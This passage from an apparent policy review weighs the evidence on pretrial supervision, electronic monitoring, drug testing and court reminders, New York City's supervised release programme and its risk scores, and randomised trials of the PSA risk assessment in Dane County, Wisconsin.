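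The third weakness is the most serious. About 53 percent of the people sent to supervision never came to the orientation meeting, and the lottery included only those who attended. Within 30 days, 30 percent of the absentees had missed court, compared with 9 percent of the attendees. The trials therefore tested stricter supervision on only the more cooperative half of the people it was meant for.

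Goldkamp and White also found that both versions produced much lower rates of missed court and rearrest than the city had recorded when it released similar people without conditions. They took this as a sign that supervision itself helps. But the earlier figures came from a period with no orientation meeting to filter people out, so at least part of the difference must come from comparing a cooperative group with an unfiltered one. Everyone in the lottery was supervised, so the trials can't show whether supervision helps.

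### Any supervision against none

The evidence for supervision comes mostly from comparisons with no supervision. APPR's *Pretrial Monitoring*, a research summary revised in April 2025, collects these comparisons.

In 2013 Lowenkamp and VanNostrand, the two researchers behind the PSA, compared supervised and unsupervised defendants among more than 3,900 people in two states. They matched the groups on state, sex, race, age, risk score and time on release. Among supervised defendants, 93 percent appeared in court, compared with 88 percent of the others. Almost the same share of each group avoided arrest, 78 and 77 percent. If the match was good, supervision cut the share of people who missed court from 12 percent to 7 percent, a large effect for a cheap service.

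Matching can only adjust for differences that appear in the records. A judge may have ordered supervision for people with a stable address, because staff could reach them, which would make supervision look more effective than it is. Or the judge may have ordered it for people who seemed chaotic at the hearing, which would make it look less effective. APPR classes the study as descriptive and advises against drawing strong conclusions from that kind of work. The same applies to a study in Orange County, California, where people released under supervision missed court at a 43 percent lower rate than people released on cash bond without supervision. People who can raise a bond differ from people who can't in ways other than their bail terms, and those differences could also affect whether they appear.

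A policy change in Philadelphia offers a better comparison. In February 2018, the city's new district attorney announced that prosecutors would stop seeking cash bail in a range of cases, according to The Appeal's *Study Measures Impact of Larry Krasner’s New Bail Policy in Philadelphia*. The policy also cut the share of affected cases with supervision from 11 to 2 percent. Court appearance went from 70 to 69 percent, and the share of people who reoffended went from 19.8 to 17.4 percent. APPR reports that neither change was statistically significant. Cato Institute's *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct* reports that the overall release rate stayed the same, so detention can't explain the result.

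In this study, people did not choose their conditions and judges did not pick out the promising ones, so the design is good at separating cause from coincidence. Its weakness is that only 9 in every 100 people lost supervision. If supervision had been raising attendance by 10 percentage points among them, removing it would have lowered the overall rate by 0.9 points, almost exactly the drop that occurred. The data are therefore equally consistent with supervision being useless and with it being fairly useful. They do show that a city can withdraw supervision from people with low-level charges without a visible collapse in attendance.

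In a much larger federal study in 2009, VanNostrand and Keebler sorted 172,515 released defendants from 93 of the 94 federal districts into five risk groups. Within each group, they compared the failure rates of defendants who had conditions such as drug testing, treatment, housing or location monitoring with those of defendants who had none. They counted a missed court date or a new arrest as a failure. Among the lowest-risk defendants, those with conditions failed slightly more often, by 1 to 2 percent.

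The study's large sample does not remove selection bias, because federal judges chose who got conditions after seeing the defendants and hearing from pretrial officers. The outcome also combines missed court dates with arrests, and the "conditions" range from a shelter bed to an ankle monitor, so the study can't show whether a monthly meeting improves court appearance.

Cohen and Hicks (2023), in *The Imposition of Pretrial Conditions on Released Federal Defendants*, studied 223,260 people from fiscal years 2012 to 2020. They used the number of release conditions, which averaged nine per person, as a rough measure of supervision intensity. After adjusting for risk score, charge, age, time on release and officer contacts, they found no link between the number of conditions and missed court at any risk level. In the two lowest risk groups, people with more conditions were more likely to be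 arrested.

Only 2.4 percent of the federal defendants missed court, which leaves little room for improvement. Judges also add conditions when they expect trouble, which could hide a real benefit because the people most likely to fail would get the most conditions. The study is still a useful check on the 2009 results because it covers the same system and uses risk scores that officers actually recorded.

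### The risk principle

Committees that put the most contact in the top tiers often cite the risk principle, the claim that intensive supervision helps higher-risk people but has no effect on lower-risk people or harms them. The principle comes from research on people serving sentences, which found that programmes tended to reduce reoffending most among people with high risk and many needs, such as addiction or unemployment, and sometimes made things worse for others. A common explanation is that demanding programmes disrupt the jobs or family life that keep low-risk people out of trouble.

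Applying the principle before trial changes two things. The main goal becomes getting someone to a handful of hearings over some months, which has little in common with changing the habits that lead to crime. And the pretrial tiers mostly add check-ins, whereas the sentenced programmes that worked usually offered treatment or services. Cohen and Hicks summarise studies of intensive supervision on probation and parole, in which closely supervised people were rearrested about as often as others but broke the technical rules of their supervision more often. So even for sentenced people, the principle gives little support to a tier that mainly adds more frequent reporting.

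The principle holds up reasonably well before trial for low-risk people. Both federal studies found that low-risk people with more conditions had worse results, and the MDRC study found no gain from low-intensity supervision. These findings favour assigning no supervision at the lowest-risk levels of a matrix.

The top tiers would be justified if high-risk people benefit from stricter supervision. The findings below cover people at the higher end of each study's risk scale.

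| Source | Comparison | Effect on court appearance | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowenkamp and VanNostrand, 2013 | Supervision against none | 90% against 80% appeared | Weak: matched on recorded facts only |
| VanNostrand and Keebler, 2009 | Conditions against none | Better, but the outcome includes arrests | Weak: judges chose who got conditions |
| Cohen and Hicks | More against fewer conditions | No difference | Weak for the same reason, though with more controls |
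| Goldkamp and White, high-risk trial | Calls against calls plus meetings | No significant difference | Random, but badly delivered and without the no-shows |
| Valentine and Picard, rural site | One against three meetings a month | No significant difference | Strong at the cutoff, though imprecise |

VanNostrand co-wrote both studies that found a benefit, and neither study's design can confirm it. The comparison in the 2009 study is especially weak because 96 percent of the people in the high-risk range had conditions. The result for that range depends on comparing them with the remaining 4 percent, whom judges must have had unusual reasons to release without any.

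The better-designed studies found no improvement from stricter supervision, but they compared only levels of supervision, since everyone in them was under some. A high-risk person may therefore do better with a monthly meeting than with no contact, but no better with three meetings than with one. That interpretation fits all five rows of the table. It would justify a matrix with a single supervised tier for people with high FTA scores, but not the upper steps of a five-tier grid.

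In New Orleans, for example, face-to-face meetings increase from one a month at Level III to two at Level IV. The rural county tested a larger increase in supervision and detected no effect. There is no good evidence that the second meeting would make the hypothetical 22-year-old, who falls in Level IV, more likely to come to court.

APPR is more hopeful about supervising high-risk people. Its 2025 summary says supervision "shows more promise" for the people least likely to succeed, citing the 2013 and 2009 studies, but adds that researchers still need to establish whether the risk principle applies before trial. APPR otherwise stays close to the evidence above, finding that supervision is associated with somewhat higher court appearance, has no clear effect on arrests, and works no better when it is more intensive.

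Valentine and Picard suggest that services might work where check-ins don't. They cite a supportive housing programme for people with frequent police contact, which reduced both police encounters and time in jail. Providing such services would be closer to the original risk principle, but it differs from what most matrices recommend.

### Ankle monitors and drug tests

The strictest supervision tiers often add electronic monitoring, usually with a GPS ankle bracelet that lets staff track a person's location. According to APPR's *Pretrial Location Monitoring* (2023), electronic monitoring came on the market in 1984, and courts at first used it as an alternative to detention. Many matrices now recommend it for people who would be released anyway.

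Anderson, Valentine and Holman (2023), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Pretrial Special Conditions*, tested monitors and drug and alcohol testing in four jurisdictions, using cases from the same period as the MDRC cutoff study. They estimated how likely a court was to order a monitor for each person, based on age, race, risk score, charge and other facts. They then paired each person who got a monitor with someone who was equally likely to get one but did not.

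| Condition | Attended every court date, without and with | No new arrest, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic monitoring | 86.2% and 86.7% | 76.1% and 67.4% |
| Drug and alcohol testing | 76.9% and 76.8% | 76.0% and 75.5% |

The monitors made no difference to court attendance in a sample of about 2,300 cases from one city. Among about 7,100 cases from two cities, the arrest rate was almost 9 percentage points higher for people with monitors. Staff may have caught breaches that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, or arrested people for breaking the monitoring rules. Judges may also have assigned monitors to people who were riskier in ways the data don't show. The researchers call these results exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

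Another test used the cutoff method in the urban site, where the matrix recommended monitors above certain scores. Judges mostly ignored the recommendations. Among released people, 19 percent of those just above the cutoff got a monitor, compared with 14 percent of those just below it. That difference was too small for the test to detect anything short of an enormous effect on court appearance.

*Release, Detain, or Surveil?* (Rivera 2022) estimates the effects of monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, using the near-random assignment of defendants to bond court judges, some of whom ordered monitors more readily than others. Compared with plain release, monitoring reduced missed court dates and low-level new charges, but it led to more new cases for violating the bond. Some of the people who came to court were charged with breaking the monitoring rules. This design is stronger than matching,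 and the study is the best evidence that monitors can improve attendance.

The case for a monitor depends heavily on what would happen without one. Even an ineffective monitor leaves a person much freer than jail would, but it is an added restriction for someone the judge would have released anyway. The MDRC comparison of monitored and unmonitored release applies to people in the latter group. A matrix that assigns monitors to a tier for people already approved for release uses them where the case for them is weaker.

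Electronic monitoring is a considerable burden. One of the MDRC jurisdictions paid about $12 a day for each monitor, a total of more than $80,000 a month. Elsewhere, wearers often paid some or all of the cost. Wearers must also charge the device, sometimes for hours a day, and get approval for ordinary errands. Anderson and colleagues observe that neither monitors nor drug tests were designed to get people to court.

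The analysis of drug and alcohol testing had a far larger sample, about 33,000 cases for court appearance and 54,000 for arrest, and found no overall effect on either. In two of the four places, people who had to take tests were arrested less often than their matches, and in the other two they were arrested more often. The two with worse results tested the largest share of released people. Testing may help a small group with a real drug or alcohol problem and make things worse for everyone else, though with only four places the pattern could easily be due to chance. Anderson and colleagues note that testing can easily cost a person $60 a week and also requires short-notice appointments during working hours.

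### Court reminders

A court reminder costs a few pence or takes a phone call, and it restricts nobody. Reminders address forgetting, the most common reason for missing court that courts can do something about. APPR's matrix guide reports that they improve court appearance by 30 to 50 percent, but the results of older trials are less encouraging.

Philadelphia tried three forms of contact with defendants in the 1990s, with random or near-random assignment. In November 1995, staff explained the next steps to some defendants in court, gave them a card and told them to phone in within a day. Of these defendants, 31 percent missed court, compared with 34 percent of the others. In the 1996 medium-risk trial described above, a call the night before court lowered the rate of missed court from 22 to 20 percent. In late 1997, staff phoned half of a group of 423 people to remind them of their orientation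 meeting. Of those called, 56 percent attended the meeting, compared with 51 percent of the others. A month later, the rates of missed court were 18 and 19 percent, respectively.

All of these differences favour the reminder, but none is statistically significant. The calls also often failed to connect. Goldkamp and White found that almost everyone staff reached in person came to orientation, while most people with wrong numbers or no phone did not. As with the calls in Coconino County, the gap between these groups exaggerates the call's effect.

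*Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) tested text message reminders in a large randomised trial in New York City and found that they cut missed court dates by about 21 percent. This is one of the few effects in the field measured in a randomised experiment, and it is below the range that APPR gives. The people in the trial had a summons for a low-level offence, so the effect on people facing felony charges could be smaller or larger.

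The MDRC cutoff study seems to contradict this. Its low-intensity group was supposed to get reminders and its no-supervision group was not, yet the two attended court at almost the same rate, which surprised Valentine and Picard. Their figures may explain the result. They report that 59 percent of the no-supervision group ended up under supervision, so most of that group would have had reminders too. If a reminder cuts missed dates by a fifth, from 33 in 100 to about 26, and only 27.5 more people in every 100 got one, the gap between the groups would be roughly 2 points, too small for the study to detect.

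Agencies can send court reminders without a risk score, and New Orleans already texts everyone, whatever their tier. A score could still help an agency decide who gets a more expensive service, such as a live call or a ride to court.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

Many release orders contain conditions for which there is no evidence either way. APPR found no evaluations of no-contact orders, curfews or ignition interlocks, which stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. A court may still have good reason to order some of these conditions. A no-contact order, for example, protects a particular person whether or not it improves court attendance. A curfew included in a matrix tier simply because the tier is high is harder to defend.

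Researchers also haven't studied how agencies should respond when people break their conditions. One agency might phone a person who skips a check-in, while another asks the judge to send that person back to jail, and nobody knows which approach gets more people to court. The choice matters more when people have more conditions, because each one is another rule to break. In the federal data, 9 percent of released people had their release revoked, almost four times as many as missed court. Cohen and Hicks found that people with more conditions were more likely to have their release revoked at every risk level. Averaged over all the levels, each additional condition was associated with about 7 percent higher odds of revocation. At that average rate, a person with five more conditions than another would face about 40 percent higher odds, with no measurable gain in attendance.

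## New York City's supervised release programme and its score cutoff

From 2016 to 2019, New York City used a risk score to decide who could get supervised release instead of bail. MDRC's evaluation of the New York programme compared supervised release with whatever judges would have ordered without the programme, whereas its study of supervision intensity compared different levels of contact.

### A safety score in a state that ignores safety

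New York is the only state that limits judges to considering the risk that someone will not return to court, according to Skemer and Brennan (2024) in *Comparing Pretrial Supervision Modes*. However, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) note in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* that the statute also lists factors with no proven link to attendance. In 2022 lawmakers extended three of these factors to all cases, including whether the allegations involve "serious harm".

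The officials who planned the programme wanted to know who might commit a new felony before they agreed to supervise people, so they used a score that predicted felony arrests. Staff told judges only whether a person was eligible. *Pursuing Pretrial Justice Through an Alternative to Bail* (Skemer, Redcross and Bloom, 2020), MDRC's final evaluation, lists the points that make up the score.

| Factor | Points |
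|---|---|
| Age | 16–19: 6; 20–29: 1; 30–39: −3; 40 or over: −4 |
| Another case open | Yes 1, no −1 |
| First arrest | Yes −3, no 3 |
| Warrant in the past four years | Yes 1, no −1 |
| Misdemeanour conviction in the past year | Yes 2, no −2 |
| Felony conviction in the past nine years | Yes 1, no −1 |
| Drug conviction in the past nine years | Yes 2, no −2 |
| Full-time work, study, training or caregiving | Yes −2, no 2 |

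Scores range from −16 to 18. People who scored 5 or more were ineligible until June 2019, when the city raised the threshold to 9. If the hypothetical 22-year-old's missed court date led to a warrant, and the misdemeanour was more than a year old and unrelated to drugs, the score would be −1 with a full-time job and 3 without one, so the person would qualify either way. A 19-year-old with the same record would score 4 with a job and 8 without one. Before the change, an unemployed 19-year-old could therefore lose the alternative to bail, and end up in jail, because of a risk that the judge had no legal power to consider.

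The programme took people charged with misdemeanours or most non-violent felonies, but not those accused of domestic violence or with a violent felony case already open. Until June 2019 they also had to name someone in the community whom staff could reach. Defence lawyers decided whether to ask for screening, and usually asked only when they expected the judge to set bail. Between May 2017 and January 2019, 72 percent of the 287,297 cases in which police brought the defendant to court in custody had eligible charges, but staff screened fewer than 10 percent of those. When a person met every condition, judges chose supervised release 58 percent of the time.

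After release, the score also helped to set the supervision level.

| Score | Misdemeanour | Felony | Either, with an aggravating factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 to −5 | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| −4 to 0 | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| 1 to 4 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |

Aggravating factors included unstable housing and serious mental health or drug problems. Level 1 required one meeting a month, Levels 2 and 3 required two calls and one or two meetings a month, and Level 4 required a call and a meeting every week. Case managers, many of them social workers, followed this grid for 92 percent of clients. They also referred about a quarter of clients to voluntary services such as job programmes.

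### What MDRC found at the cutoff

The evaluation covered 10,347 people whom staff had screened and whose cases began between May 2017 and April 2018. As in the intensity study, Skemer and colleagues used regression discontinuity, here measuring the gap in each outcome at a score of 4. Eligibility raised enrolment from almost zero to 55 percent and lowered the share of people with bail by nearly 25 percentage points. The researchers assumed that the programme affected only those who enrolled, so they divided each gap by 0.55. This turned the 25-point fall in bail among everyone eligible into a 45-point fall among those who enrolled.

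| Outcome for people who enrolled | With the programme | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge set bail | 0% | 45% |
| Judge ordered ROR | 0% | 44% |
| In jail after the first hearing | 2% | 37% |
| Days in jail before the case ended | 5 | 13 |
| Days until the case ended | 143 | 86 |
| Days at liberty with the case open | 128 | 64 |
| Bench warrant, usually for missing court | 34% | 24% |
| New arrest within nine months | 67% | 72% |
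| New violent felony arrest within nine months | 9% | 6% |
| New arrest while the case was open | 56% | 38% |
| Conviction | 77% | 88% |

The programme kept people out of jail. It also raised the share of cases dismissed from 13 percent to 23 percent, probably because people in jail often plead guilty to get out, and people at home have less reason to.

The effect on court appearance is less clear. Skemer and colleagues concluded that the programme did not raise the warrant rate, since the 10-point increase fell just short of statistical significance. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of half a point to a rise of 20 points, so the data fit a substantial increase much better than a decrease. They also argued that enrolled people had twice as long to miss a hearing. Per 100 days at liberty, there were about 26 warrants for every 100 people with the programme and 38 without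 it. That comparison favours supervised release, but it is rough, because the researchers had no count of hearings. Courts should still expect more people to miss at least one date with the programme.

The results on arrests also depend on the period. Over a fixed nine months, Skemer and colleagues found no significant difference in new arrests of any kind, though the estimate for violent felonies is consistent with anything from no change to a 6-point rise. While the case was open, arrests rose by a significant 18 points, which they attribute to longer cases. Most states let judges consider arrests in that period, so officials elsewhere may care more about the second figure.

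Arnold Ventures, in *As Pretrial Reform Builds National Momentum*, summed up the evaluation as finding "only upsides" and "zero risk to community safety". But the programme had a downside for the 44 percent who would have gone home without conditions, and the estimates are too imprecise to support the claim of zero risk.

All these estimates describe people near the eligibility cutoff. Among everyone in the evaluation who enrolled, the average score was −3, the warrant rate was 16 percent and 41 percent had a new arrest within nine months. Skemer and colleagues think most of the findings extend to scores somewhat above and below 4.

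### "No worse than bail" and "better than plain release"

The city designed supervised release to replace bail, but near the cutoff it replaced ROR just as often. This makes the results hard to apply, because the legal standard differs between the two groups. Supervised release is milder than bail a defendant can't pay, so for those defendants it only has to work as well as bail. Defendants the judge would have released anyway face added check-ins and the risk of breaking a rule, so for them it has to work better than ROR.

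An average over both groups can't show how the programme affected each one. Suppose that 50 of 100 people would otherwise have had bail and 50 would have had ROR. Without the programme, 7 of the bail group and 17 of the ROR group miss court. With it, 12 of each group do. Supervision would have reduced absences in the ROR group, while release from jail would have increased them in the bail group. But the total is 24 in both cases, as it would be if the programme had no effect on anyone.

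Judges in Manhattan would have set bail for 64 percent of enrolled people, compared with an average of 44 percent in the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens. This allows a rough check on whether the programme worked very differently for people who would have had bail set and people who would not. If it did, its effect on warrants should differ in Manhattan. The researchers found no such difference, but the borough samples were small, so they could have missed a moderate one.

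Supervised release required calls and meetings that ROR did not. Of the 11,004 people who enrolled between March 2016 and January 2019, 41 percent broke a programme rule at some point, and 24 percent missed a call or meeting. If staff couldn't reach someone within 48 hours of a missed appointment, they had to tell the court, and the judge could issue a warrant or set bail. Only about 4 percent of people with eligible charges enrolled, mainly because the lawyers controlled screening.

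### The earlier Manhattan programme

The Criminal Justice Agency, the nonprofit that runs much of the city's pretrial work, had tested supervised release in Queens from 2009 and in Manhattan from 2013. *Reducing Unnecessary Pretrial Detention* (Solomon and Ferri, 2017) evaluated the Manhattan programme for the agency. That programme accepted people charged with certain non-violent felonies and limited eligibility by prior convictions instead of a risk score.

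Researchers matched 560 clients, admitted between April 2013 and December 2014, with 560 people who appeared eligible but whom staff had not screened, often because nobody from the programme was on shift. They matched the groups on sex, age group, ethnicity, criminal convictions and type of charge. Judges had released 241 of the comparison group on their own recognizance and set bail for the other 319, a mix close to the one MDRC later estimated.

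| Outcome | Clients | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 4% | 7% |
| Missed court and did not return within 30 days | 2% | 2% |
| New arrest | 26% | 23% |
| New felony arrest | 10% | 9% |
| Conviction | 78% | 75% |
| Jail or prison sentence, if convicted | 33% | 52% |

The first four rows leave out people in the comparison group who were never released before trial. Solomon and Ferri call the difference in new arrests statistically significant, but a simple test on groups of this size doesn't support that. The match did not account for past warrants or anything a lawyer or judge might have noticed about the person, so it is weaker evidence than MDRC's cutoff analysis. Clients' first court date came after 31 days on average, compared with 66 for people on ROR, which may have helped attendance as much as supervision did.

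The reduction in jail time is more convincing. In the comparison group, 145 people spent an average of 60 days in jail, staying until their cases ended, and another 153 spent an average of 13 days there. That is about 10,700 days, or an average of 19 for each of the 560.

### After the 2020 bail law

In January 2020, New York abolished bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Supervised release became available whatever the charge or score, so the cutoff disappeared, as did defence lawyers' power to keep clients out of screening. Judges who could no longer set bail had to choose mainly between release on recognisance and supervised release. In April, lawmakers voted to reverse parts of the bail change, with effect from July.

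In late 2019, the city introduced a new release assessment that predicts court attendance. According to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, two research teams used data on 1.6 million arrests from 2009 to 2015 to choose eight factors, six from the criminal record and two about community ties. Staff learn about those ties in an interview, a step the PSA's developers had decided was not worth the effort. Luminosity, the firm of PSA developer Marie VanNostrand, helped develop the assessment.

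Scores run from 0 to 25, and higher is better. The assessment recommends ROR for anyone who scores 19 or more. For scores from 12 to 18, the recommendation also depends on the charge and may be ROR, "consider all options" or no ROR. People charged with violent felonies need a higher score for ROR, although Goh and colleagues report that this group is more likely than others to return to court.

The agency's own researchers tested the assessment on cases from 2022 and 2023 in *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025). Goh and colleagues report an AUC of 0.796 from that work, well above the 0.55 to 0.71 that studies have found for the PSA's failure-to-appear score. Different courts and definitions may explain part of the gap. Among released people, 90 percent of those with an ROR recommendation attended every court date,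 compared with fewer than half of those who scored 11 or lower. The agency updated the attendance rates behind the assessment in March 2026 (*Updating the Data*, 2026).

Judges often order something stricter than the assessment recommends. Goh and colleagues studied 251,917 arraignments (first court hearings) from 2021 to 2023.

| Charge | ROR recommended | ROR ordered | ROR ordered when recommended |
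|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Non-violent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% |

In violent felony cases with an ROR recommendation, judges ordered ROR for 26 percent of Black people and 43 percent of white people. Adjusting for criminal history, housing and other factors reduced the 17-point gap to 9 points. The data don't show whether the judges had looked at the recommendation.

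### Phone calls against meetings in Queens

During the pandemic, supervised release moved to the phone. When in-person meetings resumed, Skemer and Brennan used the change to run a randomised trial in Queens. Between March and October 2022, they assigned 444 people to remote supervision and 410 to a mix of calls and meetings. The programme now had five levels. At Level 3, for example, the remote group had three calls a month, while the mixed group had one call and two meetings. Over six months, the two groups had about the same number of contacts, but the remote group averaged 2 in-person meetings and the mixed group averaged 10.

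| Outcome after six months | Remote | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| No bench warrant | 88% | 87% |
| No new felony charge | 81% | 79% |
| Share of required check-ins attended | 73% | 67% |
| Reported to the court for missing check-ins | 34% | 42% |

The first two differences are not significant, and their confidence intervals rule out remote supervision being worse by more than about 3 points on warrants and 4 on felony charges. This is much stronger evidence of no worse outcomes than the intensity study provided. The other two differences are significant, though the attendance figure covers only 488 people. Clients said that meetings took time away from work, and one described travelling in for a ten-minute conversation.

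The trial left out people facing gun charges and people who missed their intake appointment for 30 days, so it provides little evidence about those with the greatest difficulties. Courts also held many hearings by video at the time, which made them easier to attend. These figures appear to be the programme's latest published outcomes, and they cover one borough.

They also suggest that judges were ordering supervision for many people who may not have needed it. The assessment had recommended ROR for 76 percent of the participants, yet 46 percent were at Level 5, the strictest. One staff member told the researchers that judges raise the level as a "liability thing". Everyone in the trial had some supervision, so the trial can't show whether those participants would have returned to court as reliably without any.

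## Trials that gave or withheld the recommendation

New York's figures show how often judges go beyond the recommended terms, but not what the same judges would have ordered without a recommendation. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School has run trials of the PSA that address this. In each case, something close to a coin flip decided whether the judge saw the scores and the matrix recommendation. Results have come from Dane County, Wisconsin, and four counties in Utah. Arnold Ventures paid for part of the work.

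### Dane County's matrix and its trial

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how bail worked in Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison and had about 540,000 residents in 2018. A court commissioner saw people who were still in jail, usually about two days after arrest, and chose between a signature bond and a cash bond. A signature bond is unsecured, and because the county rarely tried to collect, it worked much like ROR. A cash bond requires the whole sum up front, because Wisconsin has no bail bond companies. State law allows holding someone without any bond, but the procedure is so burdensome that the researchers found no case in which anyone had tried it. A high cash bond was therefore the practical way to keep a person in jail.

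The county's matrix was a version of the DMF, the PSA's original matrix. It recommended either a signature bond or cash bail, along with a level of supervision for people who were released. Levels I to III set how often staff phoned or met the person and what monitoring was available. Level 0 was for people whom the commissioner sent to supervision even though the matrix recommended none.

The commissioner decided whether to send someone to supervision but rarely chose the level. Pretrial staff applied the level in the matrix when a case had a PSA printout and used their own judgement when it didn't. So the trial changed both the information the commissioner had and how staff set supervision.

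The trial used case numbers instead of a coin flip to decide who got the recommendation. A clerk numbered each case in sequence as it arrived. If the number was even, the commissioner, the prosecutor and the public defender each got a printout with the scores, the criminal history behind them and the matrix recommendation. If it was odd, they got no printout, and the software would not print one. Everyone in the room could see the number, so mistakes were easy to spot.

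The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Greiner and colleagues' interim report covers the 2,262 cases from the first 12 months, 1,131 in each group, with a year of follow-up. These provided roughly a fifth of the information the researchers expected from the full trial. The groups were very similar in age, race, sex, charge and PSA scores. About 70 percent of the cases involved a felony charge, partly because many people accused of misdemeanours could pay a standard sum and leave before any hearing.

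One drawback of assigning cases rather than people was that someone arrested twice could land in both groups. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, also heard the overwhelming majority of cases in both. He told the researchers that as he got used to the PSA, he got better at guessing the missing scores in the odd-numbered cases. If his guesses were accurate, the trial understates the PSA's effect on a judge who has never used it.

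### What the printout changed

Overall, 69 percent of people got a signature bond with the printout and 71 percent without it, a difference well within chance. But the rate was higher with the printout at some scores and lower at others, as the next table shows.

| Score | NCA score: with printout | NCA score: without | FTA score: with printout | FTA score: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5 | 84.5 | 89.1 | 85.6 |
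| 2 | 92.0 | 86.2 | 80.1 | 78.6 |
| 3 | 87.0 | 79.3 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| 4 | 64.7 | 71.9 | 56.0 | 60.2 |
| 5 | 45.5 | 55.8 | 36.0 | 45.9 |
| 6 | 25.0 | 41.3 | 17.1 | 35.6 |

When they had the printout, Hanson and his colleagues were more lenient towards people with low NCA scores and harsher towards people with high ones. The gap in signature bond rates between people with NCA scores of 2 and 6 grew from 45 to 67 percentage points. Greiner and colleagues report significant differences at every NCA score except 1, and at FTA scores of 5 and 6. They made many comparisons without correcting for this, so the difference at any single score is less reliable than the overall pattern.

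The NCA score shows the clearer effect, which is odd because Wisconsin ties the bail amount to court appearance. But the two scores share several factors, so people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. Hanson said he read the FTA score first. The trial can't show which score influenced him, or whether either did.

The violence flag raises the same doubt. Hanson said he paid it little attention because a yes-or-no mark seemed too coarse. Yet 43 percent of people with a flag got a signature bond with the printout, compared with 57 percent without it. Greiner and colleagues suggest that the printout showed a long criminal record more clearly than the prosecutor's file did. If so, a clear list of past cases might have had much the same effect without a score.

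They also report a strong effect on consistency, because bail amounts varied much less in the group with printouts. But one or two extreme cases could have produced the whole result. The highest bail was $1 million, and in a group of 1,131 people a single order of that size would account for about half of the difference in variance.

### Missed court dates, arrests and days in jail

Greiner and colleagues found no significant effect on missed court dates, new arrests, new violent arrests or time in jail, or on several measures of racial fairness. An earlier statistical paper on the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), gives the raw counts for only each person's first case, 1,891 cases in all.

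| Outcome | With printout (948 people) | Without printout (943 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Missed court | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| New arrest | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| New violent arrest | 6.3% | 5.2% |

These figures are provisional. In a later version of the data, the overall rate of missing court is 18 percent, not 29 percent, a large revision to an outcome the trial set out to measure.

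The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. Greiner and colleagues could not rule out a change of 3.5 percentage points in the rate of missed court dates in either direction. The printout could hardly have produced a change that big, because it brought roughly six more decisions in every 100 into line with the matrix, some milder and some harsher. Even if all six had been harsher, and half of those people would otherwise have missed court, the rate would have fallen by only 3 points.

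People in the printout group spent an average of 52 days in jail before their cases ended, compared with 55.7 days in the other group. The true effect could be anywhere from 10 fewer days to 3 more. Half of all the people spent 10 days or fewer, so a small number of very long stays largely determines the average and makes the difference between the groups hard to measure.

Imai and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that the printout affected women and men differently. Women got signature bonds in 84 percent of cases with the printout and 79 percent without it, while men got them in 72 percent with it and 74 percent without it. Each group had only about 200 women, so a 5-point gap could be due to chance.

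### The judge, the judge with the PSA, and the matrix alone

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by researchers from the same team, compared the quality of decisions made by the judge alone, by the judge with the PSA, and by following the matrix recommendation with no judge. PNAS published the article in September 2025. The figures below come from the October 2024 preprint, which used the same interim sample of 1,891 cases.

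The researchers judged each decision by what the person would have done on a signature bond. A signature bond was a mistake if the person would have missed court, and cash bail was a mistake if the person would have attended. They did the same for new arrests and new violent arrests.

Nobody learns how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so researchers can't observe when cash bail was unnecessary. This is known as the selective labels problem.

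Random assignment gets around part of the problem. Suppose each group has 100 people, 70 of whom would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Researchers don't know this number, but it should be about the same in both groups because people were assigned by chance. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 50 of the 70, and the records show them as released with no new arrest. The other 20 get cash bail they didn't need. With the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 53 of the 70, so 17 get unnecessary cash bail, three fewer than without it. If the unknown number were 80, the counts would be 30 and 27, and the difference would still be three. Researchers can therefore calculate the change in unnecessary bail without knowing its level.

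The counts in the 2020 paper allow a rough estimate of how the printout changed the number of mistakes involving new arrests. The share of people who got a signature bond and had no new arrest was 52.4 percent without the printout and 53.1 percent with it, so unnecessary bail fell by 0.7 points. The share who got a signature bond and were then arrested fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent. Together, these changes amount to 1.7 fewer mistakes per 100 people, with a margin of error of about 7 points before any statistical adjustment. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for age, charge and criminal history and found no significant change in mistakes for any of the three outcomes.

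The judge and the matrix often disagreed.

| Matrix recommended | Judge ordered | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5 percent of the time when the judge could see it, up from 70 percent when the judge could not. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 people in each group, but to different kinds of people. When the judge could see the recommendations, 52 percent of those for cash bail were followed, compared with 43 percent that would have matched the judge's decision anyway.

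Estimating the results of using the matrix alone is harder, because no court followed it automatically. The records show how people behaved when the judge gave them a signature bond, whatever the matrix recommended. They don't show how the 7 to 9 in every 100 people who got cash bail against the matrix's recommendation would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results that any behaviour by this group could produce, and reported the range.

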